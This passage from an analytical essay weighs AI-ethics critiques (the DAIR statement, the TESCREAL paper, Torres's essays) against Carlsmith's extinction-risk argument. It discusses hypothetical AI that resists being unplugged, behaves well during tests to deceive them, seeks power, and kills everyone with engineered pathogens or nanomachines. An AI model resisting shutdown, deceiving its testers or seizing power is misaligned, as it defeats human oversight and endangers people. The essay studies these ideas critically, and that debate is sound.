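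A generous reader can find support here for three of Carlsmith's six premises. Competence at general tasks is a reason to think dangerous systems are feasible. The race is a reason to think companies have incentives to build them. Ignorance of how present systems work is a reason to expect trouble aligning later ones. FLI gave no reason to think that such systems would seek power, that they would get enough to disempower humanity, or that this would be a catastrophe.

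The DAIR statement responds unevenly to the letter's three claims. It calls the powerful minds imaginary but doesn't argue the point. It accepts that there is a race and blames it on profit. It doesn't reply to the claim that nobody can understand or control these systems, though it asks for disclosure of training data and architectures, which would help outsiders study them. The Future of Life Institute gave a further reason to think AGI feasible in its own defence, published the same day, which said that "no natural law or barrier to technical progress" rules out AGI and that many leading scientists and commercial labs think it achievable. The DAIR statement could not have been expected to answer that. A full reply to what the letter did contain would have taken perhaps three sentences, so its absence is a small gap, though the statement had room for it.

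Emily Bender partly filled this gap elsewhere. Reuters reported that she and Gebru had criticised the letter on Twitter. Bender's thread goes through the letter passage by passage, beginning with FLI's longtermism, which she says "already tells you something about where this is coming from". By the test, that is only an ideology charge. But she also responds to the sentence on control, saying that ChatGPT's creators could control it reliably by not offering it to everyone as an easy source of what she calls non-information. She grants that there are open questions about how neural networks turn inputs into outputs, and says that researchers would be much better placed to answer them if the labs disclosed their data, architectures and training methods.

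These are modest premise arguments. Keeping a system off the market is a form of control, but it doesn't make the system easier to align, and Carlsmith's worry is about systems that companies find attractive to deploy. Bender's point about disclosure is better. If part of the mystery is only secrecy, the letter overstated how little anyone could know. In the joint statement, the four ask for the same disclosure but don't connect it to understanding or control, so her best argument against the letter is missing from the text that newspapers quoted.

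The rest of the thread is closer to the statement. Bender denies that anyone has developed or is developing a "digital mind". FLI cites a paper on GPT-4 by Microsoft researchers and OpenAI's technical report as evidence that systems are becoming human-competitive, and she dismisses them as speculative fiction and advertising copy. The advertising remark fits the ethics side's usual complaint about who funds what, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with the tests in either document. Like the joint statement, the thread has points of agreement, on watermarks and liability. Bender says the risks have always been about power in the hands of people and never about AI that is "too powerful".

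### Max Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and FLI's president, defended the footnote citing *Stochastic Parrots* against critics in comments to Reuters, reported by Fox Business. He said that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not that they endorse the letter or that FLI endorses everything they think.

That is a reasonable rule for footnotes, and FLI broke it in the sentence about human-competitive intelligence. Bender's thread points out that *Stochastic Parrots* is about large language models, not hypothetical systems of that kind, so she and her co-authors did not endorse that sentence either. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a University of Connecticut professor whose work is in the same footnote, told Reuters that she agreed with some of the letter but disagreed with how it used her research. She had argued in 2022 that AI already in wide use could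 influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and added that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". Her objection shows what an ethics-side reply could have looked like, because it takes existential risk seriously, offers a different route to it, and doesn't depend on who wrote the letter. Dan Hendrycks, also in the footnote, agreed with the letter and said it was practical to prepare for events that look unlikely but would have dire consequences.

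Tegmark also responded to claims that Musk, who gave FLI $10 million in 2015 and was an external adviser, wanted to slow down his competitors. He found the claims "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter, which is a point about authorship rather than motive. The DAIR statement mentions Musk's wealth but does not make that charge. Its charges about motive concern academics with money from Silicon Valley, the privileged few who decide what gets built, and corporate profit, and Tegmark's reply addresses none of these.

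### Whether the letter expressed longtermism

Charges about motive and ideology can be false as well as irrelevant, and one implication of the DAIR statement can be tested. The statement treats the AI moratorium letter as an expression of longtermism, and journalists took up this reading. A picture caption in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* (2023) describes longtermists as thinking it morally imperative to do whatever is necessary to achieve a techno-utopia. If signing the letter meant endorsing that outlook, the signatories should show some sign of holding it.

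For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec contacted people who had signed the pause letter. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 of the signatories. A large majority did not, in one anonymous respondent's words, "envision the apocalyptic scenario" that parts of the letter warn about. Almost nobody had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, and another signatory had not read the whole letter.

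They signed for other purposes. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, while others wanted regulators to move or the public to pay attention. "Doomsday is not upon us," said Vardi, who valued the letter as a statement by technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield complained of "bad engineering" and asked what would happen if railway builders followed the motto "move fast and break things." Struckman and Kupiec sorted their answers into worries that include misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, concentrated power, environmental damage and what they call AI colonialism. Much of this would fit in the DAIR statement. There were exceptions, such as James Koppel, a software researcher, who said that existential risk worried him most.

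Many of the people who were unconcerned about an AI apocalypse accepted one of the premises of the argument for it. Nearly every interviewee's fears involved systems that their makers do not understand. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by maximising a reward, explained that such a system will find some way to satisfy its objective, but you don't know in advance which way, which is a reason to think alignment is difficult. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan described companies in an intense competition that they think may have a single winner, which supports the premise about incentives. A person can hold both views for decades without ever thinking about posthumans or predicting that anyone will die.

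The interviews are weak evidence about signatories in general. The paper was coursework without peer review, and its sample is skewed towards MIT. Roughly a quarter of the people approached took part, and those uneasy about their fellow signatories may have been more willing to explain themselves. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge sampling bias. Interviewees also approved how the paper represented them, which may have softened its account. Still, interviews with 37 early signatories are enough to show that people could sign without being longtermists, and it would be surprising if the thousands who signed later were all more committed.

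The signatories' beliefs do not settle what the letter meant, since they did not write it. According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff wrote the text in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, and everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. The drafters' meaning therefore has to be judged from the text. It does not mention future generations, space colonies or digital people. Its question about nonhuman minds that might "replace us" reads as a fear of something like the posthuman future the DAIR authors describe. Either a longtermist or someone who cares only about people now alive could have written every line. The notes are just as mixed. Besides the works by Bostrom and the DAIR authors, they list Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and a survey of the ethical and social harms of language models.

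The charge of longtermism holds up better against FLI as an organisation, which the DAIR statement did call longtermist and which the interviews do not test. The statement also distinguishes FLI from the signatories, expressing surprise at the signatures but not at the letter. It was published on 31 March, so it could not have taken account of what Struckman and Kupiec reported in June, which might have lessened the dismay it expresses. Häggström, Vardi and Winfield all signed the letter, but they plainly did not mean the same thing by it.

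### Where counting misleads

The percentages depend on the unit counted. Splitting the 75-word sentence about the letter's recommendations at its comma moves 46 words of agreement from hype to proposals and lowers the three kinds of charge from 45 to 39 per cent of the text. If each sentence counts equally, the charges make up 8 of 22, or 36 per cent, the same as the proposals. A critic and a supporter of DAIR could therefore report different figures, 45 and 36 per cent, and both be correct. Premise arguments stay at zero under all three methods, which is a reason to trust that figure more.

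Sentences that fit two kinds are hard to sort even when everyone agrees on the unit. The sentence about who should have a say is a proposal by its main clause, but 55 of its 71 words describe what AI is doing to migrants, women, workers and artists. If those words were counted as present harms, that kind would grow from 15 to about 22 per cent. This shift doesn't affect the complaint, because neither kind addresses the extinction argument. The sentence calling longtermism dangerous is harder to sort, because its claim that the ideology ignores today's harms is both an accusation and a reminder of those harms. A sorter who dislikes the text will count it as an accusation. The best protection against such bias is to have someone from each side sort the same page, and to publish both results with the sentences they disagreed about.

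Shares also depend on what else is in the text. If the DAIR statement had included another 400 words on labour law, the charges would have dropped from 45 to 30 per cent of the total, even with every charge still there. Comparing the number of words given to premise arguments with the number given to charges is therefore a safer guide than either percentage alone.

Space is a poor measure of an argument's quality. Carlsmith's point about chip factories takes about a dozen words, and it is a better objection to the idea of a machine quietly seizing power than many chapters would be. Including it would have taken up less than 2 per cent of the DAIR statement. Ten pages of weak premise arguments, on the other hand, would get an excellent score based on space.

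## The TESCREAL paper and its critics

Gebru and her colleagues answered the pause letter within days. She and Torres took much longer over *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which *First Monday* published in April 2024, though they were already explaining its ideas in Truthdig in July 2023. They used the paper to explain why people want to build AGI, although they had ample space to argue that AI will not wipe out humanity.

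In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, Gebru and Torres object that researchers are working towards "safe AGI" without seriously asking whether anyone can or should build it. They argue that engineers cannot properly test an undefined system for safety. They trace much of the motivation for building AGI to Anglo-American eugenics, which sought to improve the human population by controlling who had children. They add that the eugenicists' prejudices survive among people who are building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability for the harm they cause.

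Anuja Jaiswal (2025), who summarised the article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists three kinds of evidence that Gebru and Torres used: the writings of leading figures in the movement, investigative reporting on AGI projects and the money that connects them, and historical work on eugenics and transhumanism. These are sensible sources for tracing where the ambition to build AGI came from, but they can't show whether a machine with the wrong goals would be hard to stop.

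### Where the space goes

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a web guide to the article, gives section numbers for most of the claims it summarizes. Readers can use these to match parts of the article to the kinds of passage in the DAIR count and to Carlsmith's premises.

| Section | What Gebru and Torres do there | Kind | Bearing on Carlsmith's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
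| 3 | Tell the history of eugenics from Francis Galton onwards | Ideology | None |
| 4.1 | Introduce the seven ideologies | Ideology | None |
| 4.2 | Describe four properties the ideologies share | Ideology | None |
| 5.1–5.3 | Trace the term AGI and the founders and funders of the laboratories | Ideology, motive | Supports incentives |
| 6.1 | Argue that nobody can test a system with no defined task | Fits none of the nine kinds | Supports alignment difficulty |
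| 6.2 | Count the cost in energy, data and lost investment | Present harms | None |
| 6.3 | Accuse companies of evading accountability | Present harms, hype | None |
| 6.4 | Accuse companies of co-opting the idea of safety | Motive | None |

Three of the TESCREAL paper's main sections cover history, while the argument about testing is one of four subsections in section 6. Counting sections doesn't show how long they are, but the abstract gives a rough idea of what Gebru and Torres thought most important. It has one 26-word sentence on testing, followed by two sentences on eugenics and its legacy that total 79 words.

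### What the seven ideologies share

Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley named the idea in 1957, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Extropianism, a libertarian branch, got an institute in 1988. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until events move too fast for people to understand, and cosmists hope that our posthuman descendants will spread through the universe and re-engineer it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger of AI, founded the blog LessWrong in 2009 to help people reason better. Rationalism grew up around the blog, and effective altruism and longtermism came last.

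Gebru and Torres claim that these ideologies share four properties. The first is a common ancestry in transhumanism, and through it in eugenics, along with an overlapping membership. Nick Bostrom, for example, appears under four of the seven headings in Globaia's guide. The second is eschatology, or beliefs about the end of the world, since the movements promise paradise and predict doom. The third is a set of discriminatory attitudes, including an obsession with IQ and support for Charles Murray, whose work Gebru and Torres regard as scientific racism. The fourth is influence, above all through billionaires who have contributed tens of billions of dollars.

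The evidence that the communities overlap is good, since the same names recur. The evidence for discriminatory attitudes is vivid but patchy. It includes messages from a 1996 Extropian mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence and others worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, also describes an internal scoring system that subtracted points from candidates with an IQ of 100 and added points only for an IQ above 120. This shows that some prominent people held ugly views and that at least one organisation considered a crude way of ranking people. But Gebru and Torres say such attitudes are pervasive, which a survey of members could establish but a collection of quotations can't.

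None of this is evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The comparison to eschatology comes closest, because a prediction that resembles the Book of Revelation may deserve extra suspicion, but predictions of plague and nuclear war resemble it too.

### Ideology, profit and the incentive to build

In section 5, Gebru and Torres describe who promoted and funded the pursuit of AGI. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term AGI for a 2007 book co-edited by the cosmist Ben Goertzel. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, founded in 2000. DeepMind's founders approached Thiel after a 2010 conference on the singularity, and he, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn were among their early backers. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later paid for Carlsmith's report, added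 $30 million. Of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year, $500 million came from companies owned by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later committed an enormous fraud.

This is the best-supported part of the history, though it explains the founding of the laboratories better than the present race. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly reached $10 billion after ChatGPT's success. Both decisions can be explained without transhumanism. Gebru had attributed the race to the profit motive a year earlier, when she signed the DAIR statement. The two explanations are compatible, because believers may have funded the laboratories before there was anything to sell, with commercial investors following later.

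If Gebru and Torres are right about what TESCREAL believers want, they have strengthened one premise of the extinction argument, that people will have incentives to build dangerous AI systems. Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives was that narrow programs might do the work just as well. A company that only wants to make money could settle for narrow programs, but a founder who wants a superintelligence in order to abolish death and fill the galaxy could not. Gebru and Torres wrote section 5 as an accusation, but it is also a reason to think that some people will keep trying to build dangerous systems even when safer ones would be just as profitable.

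### Four harms of the race

Section 6 moves from history to present harms. Gebru and Torres say that the pursuit of a "machine-god" has already produced systems that are unsafe because nobody has limited what they are for. They say it also uses up resources and harms poor communities most. The makers of LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators, took it down in December 2023 after child sexual abuse material was found in it. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, described investors walking away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although the big companies' models perform poorly in those languages.

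The other two harms concern responsibility. When people talk about a program as though it thinks, they stop scrutinising the company that made it. *Time* had reported that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence, so that OpenAI could filter its products. Gebru and Torres also accuse AGI companies of co-opting safety, saying that a company that warns of extinction can call itself a safety organisation while it releases unsafe products and gathers power. They quote Tegmark, who was asked about present harms such as biometric surveillance and replied that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

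Tegmark's answer does seem dismissive, and it illustrates the habit that ethics writers resent. It doesn't show that he was wrong about extinction.

### A system with no defined task

The argument about testing in section 6.1 deserves the closest reading, because it is about how a system behaves and would be just as good if no transhumanist had ever lived. It has four steps:

1. Engineers establish that a product is safe by testing it against a defined job, in the conditions where people will use it.
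2. A system that can supposedly do any task has no defined job.
3. Nobody can therefore design tests to determine what people should and should not use it for.
4. Nobody can therefore show that it is safe, and people should build well-scoped systems instead.

A program's safety is easier to test when the program has a defined job. Suppose a company sells a program that looks for broken wrists in X-rays. Testers can collect X-rays like the ones hospitals will give it. If it makes no dangerous mistakes on 3,000 of them, its true rate of such mistakes is very probably below one in a thousand. (If the rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001.) The calculation is valid only if the test cases resemble the ones the program will handle in use. Nobody knows which cases to collect for a program that people may ask to diagnose a child,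 draft a treaty or run a power station, and 3,000 clean results on one mixture of questions are very weak evidence of how it will do on another.

Gebru and Torres's example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Users got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. The case shows that a general system can fail in ways its makers had not anticipated. It also shows a company noticing a fault and acting on it within a week, and people who doubt the extinction argument expect companies to do the same with more serious faults. Makers would not have that chance with a system that misbehaved only after it had become hard to switch off, but Galactica is not evidence about such systems.

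A weaker form of Gebru and Torres's argument is sound. Developers can list particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, and test a general system for each. These tests can find faults but can't show that the list is complete, which is enough to support the worry.

The argument about testing also doesn't depend on the lack of an agreed definition of AGI, though Gebru and Torres emphasize it. Globaia quotes four definitions by people who have built or taught AI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Goertzel and his co-editor wanted a program with its own worries and feelings. But a system could meet OpenAI's definition and still have no defined task, so the problem with testing would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. The dispute over definitions is an objection to the concept of AGI, one that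 Carlsmith's argument mostly avoids.

Gebru and Torres's argument about testing bears on Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment. One of the better replies to Carlsmith was that developers can test a system before they release it. If Gebru and Torres are right, that reply is weak, because passing the tests would be little evidence of how the system behaves elsewhere. Häggström distrusted tests because a clever machine might deliberately behave well during them. Gebru and Torres's objection applies even to a perfectly transparent machine, since the tests would still miss most of what it might do. Someone who accepted both objections would have more reason to be afraid than someone who accepted only one.

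The TESCREAL paper's argument can even raise Carlsmith's estimate. If a reader accepts it and raises Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty from 40 to 60 per cent, leaving his other figures unchanged, the total rises from about 5 per cent to nearly 8. If the reader also finds the history of the believers persuasive and raises the figure for incentives from 80 to 95 per cent, the total is about 9. The new figures are invented for illustration, but any reader who accepts both arguments has to raise the estimate.

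Section 6.1 therefore fits none of the nine kinds, because Gebru and Torres have given a reason to believe a premise.

Gebru and Torres disagree with much of the safety side about the remedy. They want researchers to build well-scoped systems, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic say that they can make general ones safe. If every developer followed Gebru and Torres's advice, much of Carlsmith's worry would go away, but they do not predict that developers will. A narrow purpose also does not guarantee safety. A program built only to plan military campaigns, with a good model of who holds power and why, would count as dangerous on Carlsmith's definition. Engineers could test how well it plans campaigns, but the behaviour that worried Carlsmith would lie outside that job.

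### Extinction as a belief to explain

Gebru and Torres discuss predictions of extinction in sections 4.2, 6 and 6.4. They quote Bostrom's view that "doom" is the default outcome of a misaligned AGI, and a 2023 announcement in which OpenAI said that superintelligence could disempower humanity or drive it extinct. They report that some leading figures put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 16 to 20 per cent or more, and that Yudkowsky has endorsed military strikes on rogue data centres if nothing else would stop them. They treat all this as part of the movement's creed and call utopia and apocalypse two sides of the same coin.

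The TESCREAL paper makes one complaint about the predictions themselves, that people who warn of catastrophe often say the benefits of AGI are worth the risk and go on building it. This is a reasonable ground to doubt their sincerity. But if an executive sincerely believes his product has a one in six chance of destroying civilisation and builds it anyway, Carlsmith is right to expect reckless deployment. The inconsistency reflects badly on the executive either way, but it weakens the case for the risk only if he is bluffing.

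Jaiswal's summary and Globaia's guide both go through the TESCREAL paper part by part, and neither includes a rebuttal of claims about alignment, power-seeking or takeover. Either could have left out a sentence or a footnote, but it is unlikely that both left out an argument that machines would stay obedient, or that people could stop them if they didn't.

Feasibility gets slightly more attention. Gebru and Torres point out that earlier attempts to build AGI largely failed, and that the grand promises of the 1950s ended in periods of disillusion known as AI winters. This is a premise argument, though a weak one. Past failures are some reason to expect another, but a weaker reason than they were in the 1980s, because companies now sell agents that plan and act.

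Jaiswal introduces the article by writing that a lack of intelligence is not why war, hunger and climate change persist, and that solving them takes cooperation and systemic change. This could have become a much better objection, because if intelligence alone can't end hunger, perhaps it can't conquer the world either. That would dispute Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment, which the superforecasters also doubted. A safety researcher would answer that ending hunger needs the consent of a great many people and seizing power does not. That may be right, but power also depends on people who follow orders, make repairs and deliver goods, a point that would have fit naturally in an article about the worship of intelligence.

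### Brennan's reply

The fullest reply was the essayist Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Though critical of the paper, Brennan thinks the acronym helps bring out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky, for example, wants an indefinite halt to AI research because he believes nobody knows how to build an AGI that won't kill us, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who call for delay have blood on their hands. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose agreement about voting would stand out to a medieval peasant.

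Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share the background of a conversation as though they shared every belief in it. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI and care nothing for transhumanism. This objection weakens the label as a criticism of the extinction claim. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen both belong to the bundle, then membership doesn't show whether a person thinks AI will kill us, and an attack on the bundle can't be an attack on that belief. Gebru and Torres could correctly reply that both men assume a machine far more capable than people is possible. An argument against that assumption would weaken both men's positions, but Gebru and Torres offer none apart from the record of past failures.

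Much of the essay concerns thought experiments. Torres objects to Bostrom's argument that tiny reductions in the risk of extinction can outweigh the certain deaths of many living people. Brennan answers that analytic philosophy is full of repugnant puzzles and that Torres offers little evidence that anyone acts on these. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, has consistently advised against taking harmful jobs. The worry about AI also does not depend on tiny probabilities, since people who have reorganised their lives around it generally expect the technology well before 2100.

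Brennan concludes from this that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is "about factual matters". On this view, someone who thinks that AI might drive us extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, while someone who doesn't will worry about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

The case for prioritising AI extinction risk depends on longtermism only if the probability of extinction is low. If the chance of AI killing everyone is 5 per cent, Carlsmith's estimate, the expected toll is 400 million of the eight billion people now alive, which is alarming without any theory about future generations. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected toll is 800,000, and someone who counts only the living could reasonably spend money on malaria instead, while a longtermist who also counts trillions of future people would still put AI first. Critics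 of people who think extinction is likely therefore have to dispute the probability, because rejecting the philosophy that Gebru and Torres attack would hardly change those people's conclusions.

Brennan's essay has two weaknesses as a reply to *The TESCREAL Bundle*. It deals mostly with Torres, who has written far more on the subject than Gebru, and never mentions the argument about testing. The best-known criticism of the article therefore leaves out the only part that concerns how machines behave. The essay also ends by attributing Torres's view to "a complete rejection of technological progress". Torres did once call for people to slow or completely halt technological innovation, and Brennan is persuasive about what that would do to premature babies on ventilators. But Brennan allows that Torres may have put it too strongly, and the article with Gebru ends by urging researchers to build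 well-scoped systems, which is a call for a different kind of technology.

Brennan ends by asking how likely advanced AI is in the next century, how dangerous it would be, and which treaties would help. People in AI safety want their critics to take up these questions. Brennan says that Torres's criticism of TESCREALism doesn't help to answer them, which is too harsh on section 6.1 but otherwise fair. Brennan's own case for the danger is a short paragraph saying that many experts are worried and that a misaligned system would not want us to turn it off.

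### Quarrels over the bundle

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, object on different grounds in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. In *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast, they discussed what is wrong with the acronym, the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what a different futurism might be.

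The charge of conspiracy thinking is only partly fair. A conspiracy theory needs people who hide what they are doing, and most of what Gebru and Torres cite is public, including books, grants and manifestos. They also accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these views. But linking names and sums of money does encourage loose inference. Globaia's list of donations puts a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under the heading of Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

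The mention of left futurism suggests a better objection. If socialists have also hoped to remake humanity with science, the hope isn't unique to Silicon Valley billionaires. Gebru and Torres's own history includes H. G. Wells, a socialist who wrote about eugenics in utopian terms. They could answer that a left-wing eugenicist is still a eugenicist. But then a good part of modern political thought shares the ancestry they trace, and we can learn less from it about the people who run AI companies.

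*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, makes a milder form of this complaint from within AI ethics. It includes Gebru and Torres among sceptics who risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. Its criticism concerns conceptions of AGI rather than the membership of movements, but it is similar to Brennan's.

*Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Gebru and Torres's genealogical method to their own argument. It traces their talk of millenarianism, the expectation of a coming paradise on earth, to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and Christian ideas of the millennium. Even if this genealogy is accurate, it does no more to refute Gebru and Torres than theirs does to refute Bostrom. Whether a belief's origin can ever discredit it is a separate question.

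### Whether a history has to assess the risk

The simplest defence of the article is that a history of a goal does not have to cover how dangerous the goal is, just as Carlsmith's report does not have to cover Galton.

The defence works for sections 3 to 5 but less well for section 6.4, where Gebru and Torres turn from explaining the goal to describing the effects of the warnings. They write that companies use the existential framing to escape blame for harm they have already caused. This could be true whether or not the danger is real. But their further suggestion, that the framing draws attention and money away from more useful work, depends on how large the danger is. A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe would justify diverting some attention, while a negligible chance would justify hardly any. Gebru and Torres assume the lower estimate and give readers who don't already share it no reason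 to adopt it.

A reader of the TESCREAL paper might well conclude that nobody should build AGI. Gebru and Torres argue that AGI can't be tested, that its builders are reckless and that their stated concern for safety is a cover for gathering power. Yudkowsky would agree with much of this. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

### The label since 2024

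Since publication, Gebru and Torres have mostly used the label for its original purpose. DAIR built a web page around the article with links to further reading, including a piece by Torres on effective accelerationism, the movement to speed up AI development. In it, Torres says that effective altruists and accelerationists have more or less the same vision of the future. At a Data & Society event, Gebru and Torres discussed the revival of eugenics in the technology industry with Anita Say Chan, whose book *Predatory Data* came out in 2025. Bender and Hanna recommended the article alongside their own book in *The Myth of AGI*, so the label now circulates among the people who wrote the other core texts.

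The claims have also become bolder. In the article, Gebru and Torres say that a framework with roots in eugenics motivates "much of" the goal of building AGI. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres writes that the AGI race emerged "to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia" and adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism to the framework's ancestry. The entry does not similarly qualify its claim to allow for the role of profit, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment.

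Torres also lists there the ways a critic might approach AGI. A critic can study the environmental harm done by large models, the theft of intellectual property, the exploitation of workers, or deepfakes and disinformation. A critic can also study the ideologies, which Torres calls the "root causes". The list does not include asking whether the warnings about extinction are true. Torres has tried to answer that question elsewhere, in newspaper and magazine essays.

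## Émile Torres's essays on whether AI could kill everyone

Torres used to be on the other side of this argument. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), Torres recalls reading *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, around 2006. Kurzweil had written elsewhere that a planet at our stage of technology has a better than even chance of survival. Torres was mortified, and thought that a risk of up to 50 per cent might be a reason not to develop such technologies. Over time the same book convinced them that nothing could stop the technology, so they embraced it, and ten years later they worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel. They say they belonged to the movement they now call TESCREAL from 2009 to 2019.

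### Warnings before and after the break

In 2017 Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued that AI was not an existential threat. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, replied that Shermer had not "seriously engaged with the literature". People in AI safety now make the same complaint about AI ethics writers. Shermer thought a dangerous machine would need emotions. Torres answered that a heat-seeking missile hits its target without any, an example borrowed from Häggström, and that builders destroy ant colonies without hating ants. Torres also argued that a superintelligence could act through any device within its reach, including laboratory equipment and nuclear warning systems, and agreed with Bostrom that the default outcome would be "doom". Torres (2019), in *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence*,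 warned that an AI arms race between states could be fatal to the whole species.

Torres publicly broke with longtermism before they gave up this warning. In the 2021 Aeon essay *Against longtermism*, they called the view perhaps the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. They feared that people who put humanity's supposed potential above everything else would accept terrible harm to people alive today.

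A year later, Torres (2022) wrote in the *Washington Post* essay *How AI could accidentally extinguish humankind* that the arguments for why a superintelligence might destroy us "are strong". Torres imagined a machine with orders to establish world peace that launches every nuclear weapon, because without humans there would be no war. Programmers could forbid that plan, but Torres asked about the machine's "Plan B". Torres also argued that a machine with a goal would resist being unplugged, and that governments should slow or pause the research if the researchers would not. Victor Tangermann covered the essay for the magazine Futurism under the headline *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*. The headline made a stronger claim than Torres, who had written that AI could cause human extinction.

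In 2022 Torres both rejected longtermism and feared extinction. Their career shows that these are separate questions, which is a problem for any text that treats an attack on longtermism as a reply to the warning about extinction.

In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (June 2023), Torres examines what the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement meant by "extinction" and separates three senses of the word. Terminal extinction means our species dies out for good. Final extinction means it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction means it leaves successors who lack something important, such as consciousness. Torres says that TESCREAL believers care only about final and normative extinction and would welcome a world of digital posthumans without us. Their evidence includes a 2017 paper in which the philosopher Derek Shiller offered what he called a speculative argument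 for engineering our own extinction, so that the planet's resources could go to artificial creatures with better lives.

The *Salon* essay contains no premise argument, and the three senses matter little to its warning, as Torres's own example shows. If a machine with the goal of making paperclips killed everyone, a believer would mourn the lost galactic civilisation and most other people would mourn the dead, but both would have had the same reason to stop the machine. The distinction matters when the machine does what its makers want, a case Torres has since made central.

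### Counting the Truthdig essay

The Torres essay most relevant to the safety-side complaint, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, appeared in Truthdig the same year. It runs to about 2,925 words, excluding the headline, the caption and the pull quotes, which repeat sentences from the text. Torres mostly keeps to one subject per paragraph, so the count below is by paragraph, with only one split, near the end. Block quotations are counted with the point they illustrate.

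| Kind | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Premise argument: nobody has described a plausible way to kill everyone | 472 | 16% |
| Premise argument: appeals to unimaginable technology are empty | 308 | 11% |
| Premise argument: Pascal's mugging | 276 | 9% |
| Premise argument: restatement at the end | 88 | 3% |
| Ideology | 1,169 | 40% |
| Present harms | 214 | 7% |
| Other | 398 | 14% |
| Total | 2,925 | 100% |

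Premise arguments take up 1,144 words of the essay, almost as many as the passages on ideology. Without the block quotations, their share falls from 39 to 34 per cent and that of ideology rises to 42. The 308 words on unimaginable technology could instead be counted as a concept objection, since Torres says there that the claim has stopped making sense. That would leave 836 words of premise argument, or 29 per cent. Including the paragraph in which Torres denies that the loss of a digital utopia would be a catastrophe would raise the count. By any of these counts, Torres addresses the argument in this essay.

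The order of Torres's essay may explain why people remember it differently. Torres spends the first 1,554 words, more than half the essay, on definitions, ideology and the harm OpenAI has done. They then ask whether an AGI could kill everyone, and say that they used to find the arguments "somewhat convincing" but have recently changed their mind.

### No plausible way to kill everyone

Torres quotes three scenarios. In Bostrom's, from 2014, microscopic devices spread undetected around the world and then produce nerve gas or tiny robots everywhere at once. In Yudkowsky's first, a mild cold infects most of humanity and leaves people suggestible to a certain musical tone. In his second, bacteria made of a diamond-like material feed on sunlight and air, hide in everyone's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

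The quotations fill 269 of the 472 words, and Torres's verdict on them fills 55. Torres asks whether any of it makes sense or is "utter madness", cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and says the scenarios are hardly convincing, but doesn't say what is wrong with the chemistry or the biology. Bostrom's passage was nine years old by then and had already been in print when Torres called doom the default outcome, so its weakness alone can't explain why Torres changed their mind.

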